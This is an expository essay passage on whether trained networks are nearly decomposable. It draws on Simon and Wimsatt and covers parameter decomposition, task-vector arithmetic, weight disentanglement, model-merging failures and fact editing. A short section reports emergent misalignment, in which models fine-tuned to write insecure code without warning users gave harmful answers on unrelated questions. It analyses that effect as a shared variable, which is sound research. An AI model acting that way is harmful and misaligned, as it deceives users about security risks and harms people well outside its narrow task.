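Simon's looser "empty world hypothesis" fits these results better than his example of rooms does. It holds that most things are only weakly connected with most other things, and that a tolerable description needs only a tiny fraction of all possible interactions. With 205 of 9,972 subcomponents important at a position, both members are important in only about one pair in 2,400. But the selection changes from one position to the next, and sparse selection does not imply fixed groups with strong links within them and weak links between them. Braun and colleagues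 have a procedure for clustering subcomponents, but they rarely used it because most subcomponents made sense on their own. Sparse use alone is also not evidence about the effect of training, since Lepori and colleagues found masks that isolated one rule even in networks with random weights.

### What an observer tends to find

Braun and colleagues assume that a typical network does not use all its mechanisms on every input, since otherwise nobody could divide it into functional parts. Simon worried about assumptions of this kind, and asked whether we understand the world because it is hierarchic or it appears hierarchic because the rest of it eludes us. He declined to settle the question, though he thought his evolutionary argument made the first answer "at least half the truth".

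Simon's example was a person drawing a face. People almost always begin with the outline, add the eyes, nose and mouth, and then add details to each feature. A drawing made this way easily loses the relations between details of different features. An untrained person's drawing will look hierarchic whatever the face is like.

Parameter decomposition shares this bias, because its objective rewards few, simple parts. Unlike with the drawing, however, researchers can run the parts and compare the result with the original. The rise in loss from 2.71 to 2.94 measures what the description misses, and Simon couldn't get such a measure for most of his systems. The rise doesn't show whether the network is hard to decompose or the method found the wrong parts.

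In the 1970s, the philosopher of biology William Wimsatt gave a reason to expect that a system can have several defensible sets of parts. If one divides a piece of granite by its chemistry, density or electrical conductivity, the boundaries roughly coincide, but the boundaries of organs, cell types and biochemical processes in a fruit fly do not. Trained networks are more like the fly. Lange and colleagues grouped the same units by response and by influence and got different clusters, and the subcomponents of attention layers cut across heads. Wimsatt also warned that researchers who study one part tend to simplify its surroundings, and so underestimate what crosses the boundary.

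William Bechtel and Robert Richardson would not give up decomposition for this reason. In *Discovering Complexity* (1993), they describe it as a heuristic that often works but can fail. Researchers assume that a system is nearly decomposable, assign functions to its parts, and learn from where the account breaks down. Research on attention has followed this pattern. Researchers first treated heads as the natural parts and identified one as the previous-token head. The model that Braun and colleagues decomposed has such a head, but several others do the same job, and only about 60% of its attention goes to the previous token.

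## Adding and merging task vectors as a test of weak interaction

Parameter decomposition finds parts by rewarding those that are few and simple. Fine-tuning produces another set of parts, one weight change per task, and nobody selects these changes for having little effect on one another. If two of them still work when an engineer adds both to the same network, that is evidence that they interact weakly.

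### Arithmetic with weight changes

Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, defined the task vector of a task *t* as

τ<sub>t</sub> = θ<sub>t</sub> − θ₀,

where θ₀ is the list of weights before fine-tuning and θ<sub>t</sub> the list afterwards. An engineer can add several task vectors to θ₀, subtract one, or first multiply them by a scale λ, which Ilharco and colleagues chose on held-out data.

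Most of their experiments used CLIP, a family of image classifiers trained on pictures paired with text. They fine-tuned it separately on eight tasks, such as recognising handwritten digits, cars, traffic signs and satellite photographs. Models with two task vectors added kept on average 98.9% of the accuracy of the two separately fine-tuned models. The best model with all eight vectors added kept 91.2%.

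Subtracting a task vector makes the network worse at that task. In the largest CLIP model, this lowered average accuracy on the target task from 64.8% to 19.0%. Accuracy on ImageNet, a general collection of photographs, fell only from 75.5% to 72.9%. A random change of the same size in each layer also lowered ImageNet accuracy to 72.9%, but average accuracy on the target task stayed at 60.9%. In the language model GPT-2 Large, subtracting a vector learned from toxic comments reduced the share of toxic outputs from 4.8% to 0.8% and hardly affected the model's predictions of ordinary text.

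Task vectors can also substitute for missing data. One can improve recognition of sketched lions by adding the vectors for sketched dogs and photographed lions, then subtracting the vector for photographed dogs. Such combinations raised accuracy by an average of 3.4 percentage points over the pre-trained model.

### The cross-term

Let f be one output of the network for one input, g its slope with respect to the weights and H its matrix of second derivatives. For a moderate change τ,

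f(θ + τ) ≈ f(θ) + g·τ + ½τᵀHτ.

If we write this out for τ₁, τ₂ and τ₁ + τ₂ and subtract, the slopes cancel, and so do the terms that contain only one of the task vectors. What remains is

f(θ + τ₁ + τ₂) − f(θ + τ₁) − f(θ + τ₂) + f(θ) ≈ τ₁ᵀHτ₂.

The left side is the cross-term, the part of the joint effect that remains after subtracting the two separate effects. Measuring it takes four runs of the network and no derivatives. If we treat movement along τ₁ and movement along τ₂ as two variables, the right side is the entry linking them in the matrix of the output's second derivatives, like the heat coefficient between cubicles in different rooms. The Hessian that couples weights during learning contains second derivatives of the loss instead.

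Suppose a network has two weights, both equal to 1, and computes y = w₁w₂x. One task vector changes only w₁ and the other changes only w₂, by the same amount. For x = 1:

| Change in each weight | Effect of one change alone | Effect of both | Cross-term | Cross-term as a share of the two separate effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.25 | 25% |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.1025 | 0.0025 | 2.5% |
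| 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.010025 | 0.000025 | 0.25% |

The two changes share no weight and are perpendicular, but they still interact because the two weights are multiplied together. Perpendicular task vectors therefore don't guarantee weak interaction. The table also shows that the cross-term shrinks faster than the individual effects, so any smooth network looks additive if the changes are small enough.

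A zero cross-term doesn't guarantee that merging will work either. The network in the forgetting example, which computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ with both weights starting at zero, shows this if the right answer is 1 for both tasks. Training on task A, with the input (1, 0), gives the task vector (1, 0), and training on task B, with the input (1, 1), gives (0.5, 0.5). The output is linear in the weights, so the cross-term is exactly zero for every input. But the sum of the vectors, (1.5, 0.5), gives 1.5 on task A and 2 on task B, because each vector also changes the output on the other task's input. Merging without damage thus requires that the effects add up and that each vector changes the output only on its own task's inputs.

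### Weight disentanglement

Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, put both requirements into one definition. Take a set of tasks such that no input belongs to two of them. The network is weight-disentangled for these tasks if

f(x; θ₀ + α₁τ₁ + … + α<sub>T</sub>τ<sub>T</sub>) = f(x; θ₀ + α<sub>t</sub>τ<sub>t</sub>)

for every input x of task *t*, and if the output on inputs outside all the tasks is the same as before fine-tuning. The numbers α set how far the weights move along each vector. On inputs from task 1, adding τ₂ must then change nothing, with or without τ₁, so the cross-term is zero as well.

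The disentanglement error measures departures from this ideal by comparing the merged network with each specialist on that specialist's own task. For two tasks, it is the fraction of inputs on which the predicted classes differ, summed over the tasks, so it lies between 0 and 2. It does not count changes in the output that leave the predicted class the same. In a small CLIP model, the error was smallest near the pre-trained weights and rose when the task vectors were scaled beyond their original length (α > 1).

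Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues also fine-tuned a linear approximation of each network,

f<sub>lin</sub>(x; θ₀ + τ) = f(x; θ₀) + τ·∇f(x; θ₀),

in which every cross-term is zero by construction. The table gives the average accuracy over the eight tasks after they added all eight task vectors, and the share of the specialists' accuracy that the merged model kept.

| | Small CLIP model: accuracy | Share kept | Large CLIP model: accuracy | Share kept |
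|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 48.4% | – | 64.4% | – |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, vectors added | 71.4% | 76.5% | 85.1% | 88.8% |
| Linear fine-tuning, vectors added | 76.5% | 85.4% | 88.5% | 93.5% |

The share of specialist accuracy that merging keeps overstates how well merging works, because the pre-trained models could already do part of each task. In the experiments by Ilharco and colleagues, specialists of these two sizes averaged 90.2% and 94.0% accuracy. Ordinary task vectors therefore delivered about 55% of the possible gain over the pre-trained models at the small size and 70% at the large one.

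The linear models show that much of the loss comes from spillover. The small one lost 14.6% of its specialists' accuracy even without cross-terms, which only spillover can explain. Ordinary fine-tuning lost 23.5%. The difference between the two figures is not an exact measure of interaction, because the two kinds of fine-tuning produce different vectors, but the figures suggest that interaction in the strict sense is not the main problem.

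In the linear model, fine-tuning on task A has little effect on task B if the tangent kernel between their inputs is close to zero. In a small CLIP model fine-tuned on satellite photographs, the kernel patterns that represented the task were much stronger on those photographs than on pictures of cars.

This separation comes from pre-training. When Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues started from random weights, the small network's specialists averaged 48.5% accuracy, but the merged network reached only 5.5%, hardly better than the untrained network's 5.3%. With linear fine-tuning, the specialists averaged 27.8% and the merged network reached 3.8%, so adding vectors failed even where the outputs were exactly additive. The kind of pre-training also seems to matter. After merging, a medium-sized network pre-trained only to classify ImageNet photographs kept 52.2% of its specialists' accuracy, compared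 with 80.0% for a CLIP model of the same design, though the ImageNet network also needed new output layers. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues leave open how pre-training produces the separation.

Larger models passed the test more easily. One plausible reason, which the researchers also give, is that each weight in a larger model has to change less to fit the same examples. The changes would then stay small enough that any smooth function is nearly additive, as in the last row of the two-weight table, so the improvement would be little evidence of separate parts.

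*Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* (2026) attributes the benefit of linear fine-tuning to nearly perpendicular task vectors, and proposes a penalty that enforces this directly and more efficiently. In a linear model trained by plain gradient descent, each task vector is a weighted sum of output gradients at that task's training inputs, so τ₁·τ₂ is a weighted sum of kernel values between the two tasks. If all those values are zero, the vectors are perpendicular. The vectors can also be perpendicular because positive and negative values cancel in the sum, and those values can still cause spillover on individual inputs.

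### Sign conflicts

Engineers who merge models often look for interference in the task vectors themselves. Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023), in *TIES-Merging*, identified two ways that averaging weakens useful changes. First, redundant entries in one task's vector dilute important entries in another's. Most entries are redundant, since keeping only the largest 20% preserved a specialist's performance. Second, two tasks may change the same weight in opposite directions.

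The merging method TIES sets small entries to zero, picks the sign with the larger total magnitude for each weight, and averages only the entries with that sign. Suppose four tasks change a weight by 0.6, 0.4, −0.7 and 0.01. The plain average is about 0.08. TIES discards the 0.01, then discards the third task's −0.7 because the positive total of 1.0 is larger, and sets the change to 0.5, the average of the remaining two.

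Yadav and colleagues compared several ways of combining eleven language tasks in a model with 3 billion weights. They fine-tuned only a small set of added parameters that rescale the model's activations.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Eleven separate specialists | 71.4% |
| One model trained on all tasks together | 73.1% |
| Plain average of the task vectors | 58.0% |
| Scaled sum of the task vectors | 63.9% |
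| TIES | 66.4% |
| TIES, with signs taken from the jointly trained model | 72.0% |

Merging almost matched joint training when it used the right signs, which came from a model trained on all the tasks at once. A good combined change therefore exists close to the separate ones. But because the signs came from joint training, this doesn't show that the separately learned changes were independent. If they had been independent, simply adding them would have worked.

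Counting sign conflicts is also a poor way to measure interaction. The vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) have opposite signs in half of their entries but are perpendicular. If the network's two outputs are w₁ + w₂ and w₁ − w₂, each vector changes one output and not the other. A conflict between weights implies a conflict between tasks only if individual weights are the right parts to divide the network into, and there is little reason to expect that in networks that mix signals.

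### More tasks

Merged models become less accurate as the number of tasks rises. Yadav and colleagues found almost no loss when they merged two tasks with TIES or a scaled sum, but larger losses as they added tasks. *DivMerge* (2025) tested every combination of two to seven tasks and found the same decline, including for its own method, which lost less than the others.

Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse*, fine-tuned eight language models separately on each of eight standard language tasks, then merged each model's eight specialists. With plain averaging, the merged models lost an average of between 14% and 29% of their specialists' accuracy, depending on the model. The losses varied widely by task. In a Qwen model with 7 billion weights, accuracy at judging the sentiment of film reviews fell only from 96.0%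 to 94.5%, while accuracy on WNLI, a small test of identifying what a pronoun refers to, fell from 78.9% to 19.7%.

WNLI has two possible answers, so guessing would score about 50%. The merged model scored 19.7%, much worse than guessing, as the specialist might if its answer labels were swapped. Two of the other seven tasks also ask whether one sentence follows from another. If their specialists had learned to label the two answers the opposite way, merging could have produced this result while leaving the skill intact. Cao and colleagues' scores are not enough to confirm this, but they fit a conflict over one shared variable better than general damage.

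Cao and colleagues tried five merging methods, and in a statistical test the choice of method had no detectable effect on the loss, while the choice of task had a very strong one. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, also cites work in which the success of a merge depended on both the method and the partner tasks.

To find out what predicts failure, Cao and colleagues merged all 28 pairs of the eight specialists in a smaller Qwen model. Four measures computed from the task vectors, including the share of sign conflicts and cosine similarity, did not predict the loss for any of the five merging methods. The distance between two specialists' last-layer activations on the same 40 inputs, five from each task, did predict it for four of the methods, with larger distances going with larger losses. The 28 pairs are not independent because they come from only eight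 models, so the evidence is weaker than the low p-values suggest. In another experiment, replacing the least compatible of eight tasks reduced the worst loss from 71% to 18–19%.

If two specialists' activations on the same inputs are a distance Δ apart, the merged model's activations must be at least Δ/2 from one of them, so its squared error relative to that specialist is at least Δ²/4. This bound does not apply to accuracy, because a network's activations can change without changing its answers. The measure is informative because it includes each specialist's activations on the other tasks' inputs. If every task vector affected only its own task's inputs, two specialists would have the same activations on a third task's inputs, so any distance between them there is spillover.

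A study of the cross-term gives similar evidence. *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in the Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm* (2024) found that the activations of a model with two added task vectors are roughly the sum of those of the two single-task models. Zhu (2026), in *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference*, measured the cross-term that this approximation leaves out by running the same prompt through the base model, each single-task model and the merged model, and comparing the activations entering each layer. In a language model with 1.5 billion weights, the cross-term was between 1.5% and 14% of the size of the activations. Layers mostly passed on and amplified the cross-term they received from earlier layers, and generated less of it themselves.

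Zhu then subtracted the cross-term from the activations while the merged model ran. Near the output, this removed about 19% of the measured departure from additivity. But in settings where merging ruined the model's performance, removing the whole cross-term repaired none of the damage, even when it was removed at every position in the text. The damage came from the separate effects of the task vectors. This is a single-author preprint on models with at most 7 billion weights, but its result agrees with that for the linear CLIP models, which lost accuracy even though they had no cross-terms.

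The cross-term is also hard to measure accurately because it is a small difference between four nearly equal numbers. Zhu found that rounding error from low-precision arithmetic made up 75% to 90% of a first estimate of how much of the cross-term each layer generates.

The cross-term grows quickly with the number of tasks, because two tasks form one pair and six form 15. When Zhu went from two merged tasks to six, with prompts in an instruction format, the interaction in the outputs grew 111-fold. Zhu measured it with a divergence, which rises roughly as the square of a small displacement. If every pair contributed equally, 15 contributions in random directions would raise the divergence about 15-fold, and 15 in the same direction would raise it 225-fold. A 111-fold rise would mean that many of the contributions reinforce one another, unless interactions among three or more tasks also contributed.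 The total interaction can be large even if each pair of tasks interacts weakly, as in the building with 1,000 rooms.

### How far the test reaches

Additivity is strong evidence of weak interaction only when the task vectors are large enough to produce the skills they were trained for. Merging experiments usually let the engineer shrink the vectors, and they often fine-tune with a small step size. Ilharco and colleagues found that larger step sizes harmed merged models more than they harmed specialists. A fair test would fix the scaling coefficient λ at 1, where each vector alone gives its full skill, and report the cross-term as a share of the separate effects.

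Most experiments also use very different tasks, such as recognizing digits, cars and satellite photographs. These tasks have different inputs, as the definition of weight disentanglement requires. Ilharco and colleagues found that task vectors were close to perpendicular except where the tasks were similar, as with two collections of digits. The large losses in language models came from eight tasks that all use short English texts and a few fixed answers. According to the survey, the gains from many merging methods shrink or disappear when a test requires the merged model to combine skills. One would expect merging to succeed on distant tasks even in a network that separates broad subjects but mixes everything within them.

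Eight task vectors test 28 pairs of directions, while even a small model has trillions of pairs of weights. Other pairs of directions may interact strongly, and sampling directions at random would not reveal this. Suppose 1,000 weights have no curvature of their own, and each pair has a Hessian entry of +1 or −1, chosen at random. Every weight then interacts with every other, and the strongest interaction along a single direction is about 63, but two random directions of length 1 typically have a cross-term of only about 1. Task vectors are more informative than random directions because training produced them for their effect, but a merging experiment should still include random vectors of the same size as a control. Even a large cross-term in one part of the network would not rule out blocks elsewhere.

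### Narrow training with broad effects

Some small changes affect behavior much more broadly than the merging results would suggest. In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that some language models fine-tuned to write insecure code without warning the user also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect they called emergent misalignment. The task vector for insecure code changed these models' behavior on inputs far from its own task, which violates weight disentanglement regardless of the cross-terms.

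This could happen because every topic depends on many details of every other, or because all topics depend on one shared variable that the fine-tuning changed, such as a general tendency to be helpful or harmful. Only the first explanation conflicts with Simon's second proposition, which allows groups to influence one another through an aggregate.

Let the answer on topic *j* be

y<sub>j</sub> = 2a + d<sub>j</sub>,

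where *a* is shared and each d<sub>j</sub> belongs to one topic. All start at zero. Fine-tuning on topic 1 alone until y₁ = 1 moves *a* to 0.4 and d₁ to 0.2, because the slope for *a* is twice as steep. Every other answer then rises by 0.8, although no topic acts directly on another and all cross-terms are zero. If training also included examples from the other topics, they would push *a* back towards zero, and d₁ would have to do the work. Narrow fine-tuning lacks those examples, as training on a second task does in catastrophic forgetting.

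If topics differ in how strongly they depend on *a*, the effect will be broad but uneven, as Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*. Narrow fine-tuning shifted activations in similar ways on training prompts and evaluation prompts, with an overlap in direction that they call moderate to high. A model's activations on the evaluation prompts before fine-tuning could also predict how misaligned its answers to those prompts would be afterwards. This suggests that each prompt's sensitivity was already there and that fine-tuning moved something many prompts already used. Zhang and colleagues could not find a training schedule that fitted the narrow data equally well and clearly reduced the broad effect.

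These results favour a shared variable, but the overlap is partial, so some of the effect may pass through other routes. An intervention would be a better test. If the effect passes through one variable, removing the activation shift along a single direction should restore the answers on all unrelated topics at once, and different narrow trainings that move this variable by the same amount should have the same broad effects. If it passes through details instead, each topic would need its own correction.

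Even then, the weight changes would not be nearly decomposable in Simon's full sense, which requires the influence between groups to be weak. Here it is strong enough to change how the model answers unrelated questions. A better comparison is a building with one boiler that heats every room. The rooms exchange little heat with one another, but turning up the boiler to warm one room warms them all. Fisher and Ando's theorem covers this one-way influence if the rooms hardly affect the boiler. That condition may hold while a trained network runs, but it fails during fine-tuning, when examples from one topic can move the shared variable.

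### Editing single facts

Engineers can also change a single fact in a language model, such as an actor's citizenship. A good edit changes the facts that follow from it and no others. Researchers have used "ripple effect" for both wanted and unwanted changes to other facts. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) tested whether related facts change as they should and found that prominent methods often fail to change them consistently. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) uses the term for the unwanted changes. *On the Robustness of Editing Large Language Models* (2024) reviews work reporting that edits can also damage abilities such as summarisation.

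So the same edit can change facts that depend on it too little and other facts too much. *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* (2024) explains both failures by the similarity between two facts' gradients. A small training step on fact A changes the output for fact B by an amount proportional to ∇f(A)·∇f(B), which is the tangent kernel again. The study found that the cosine similarity of the two gradients strongly indicates how far an edit spreads. Facts with similar gradients change together even if they are logically unrelated or contradict each other.

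A shared variable does not easily explain this pattern, because the effect of an edit depends on the particular pair of facts. If an edit moved only a common aggregate, its effect on other facts would depend on how much the aggregate moved, not on which fact was edited. The pair-specific coupling resembles the interference between overlapping features in superposition, where each link is specific and usually weak. The general loss of ability after editing could come from an aggregate or from many such small effects added together.

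In the first of these studies, simply putting the new fact in the model's prompt, without changing its weights, worked best for changing related facts. The network can therefore connect facts when it runs that a change to its weights leaves unconnected. So weak interaction between two weight changes is poor evidence that the corresponding pieces of knowledge interact weakly when the network runs.
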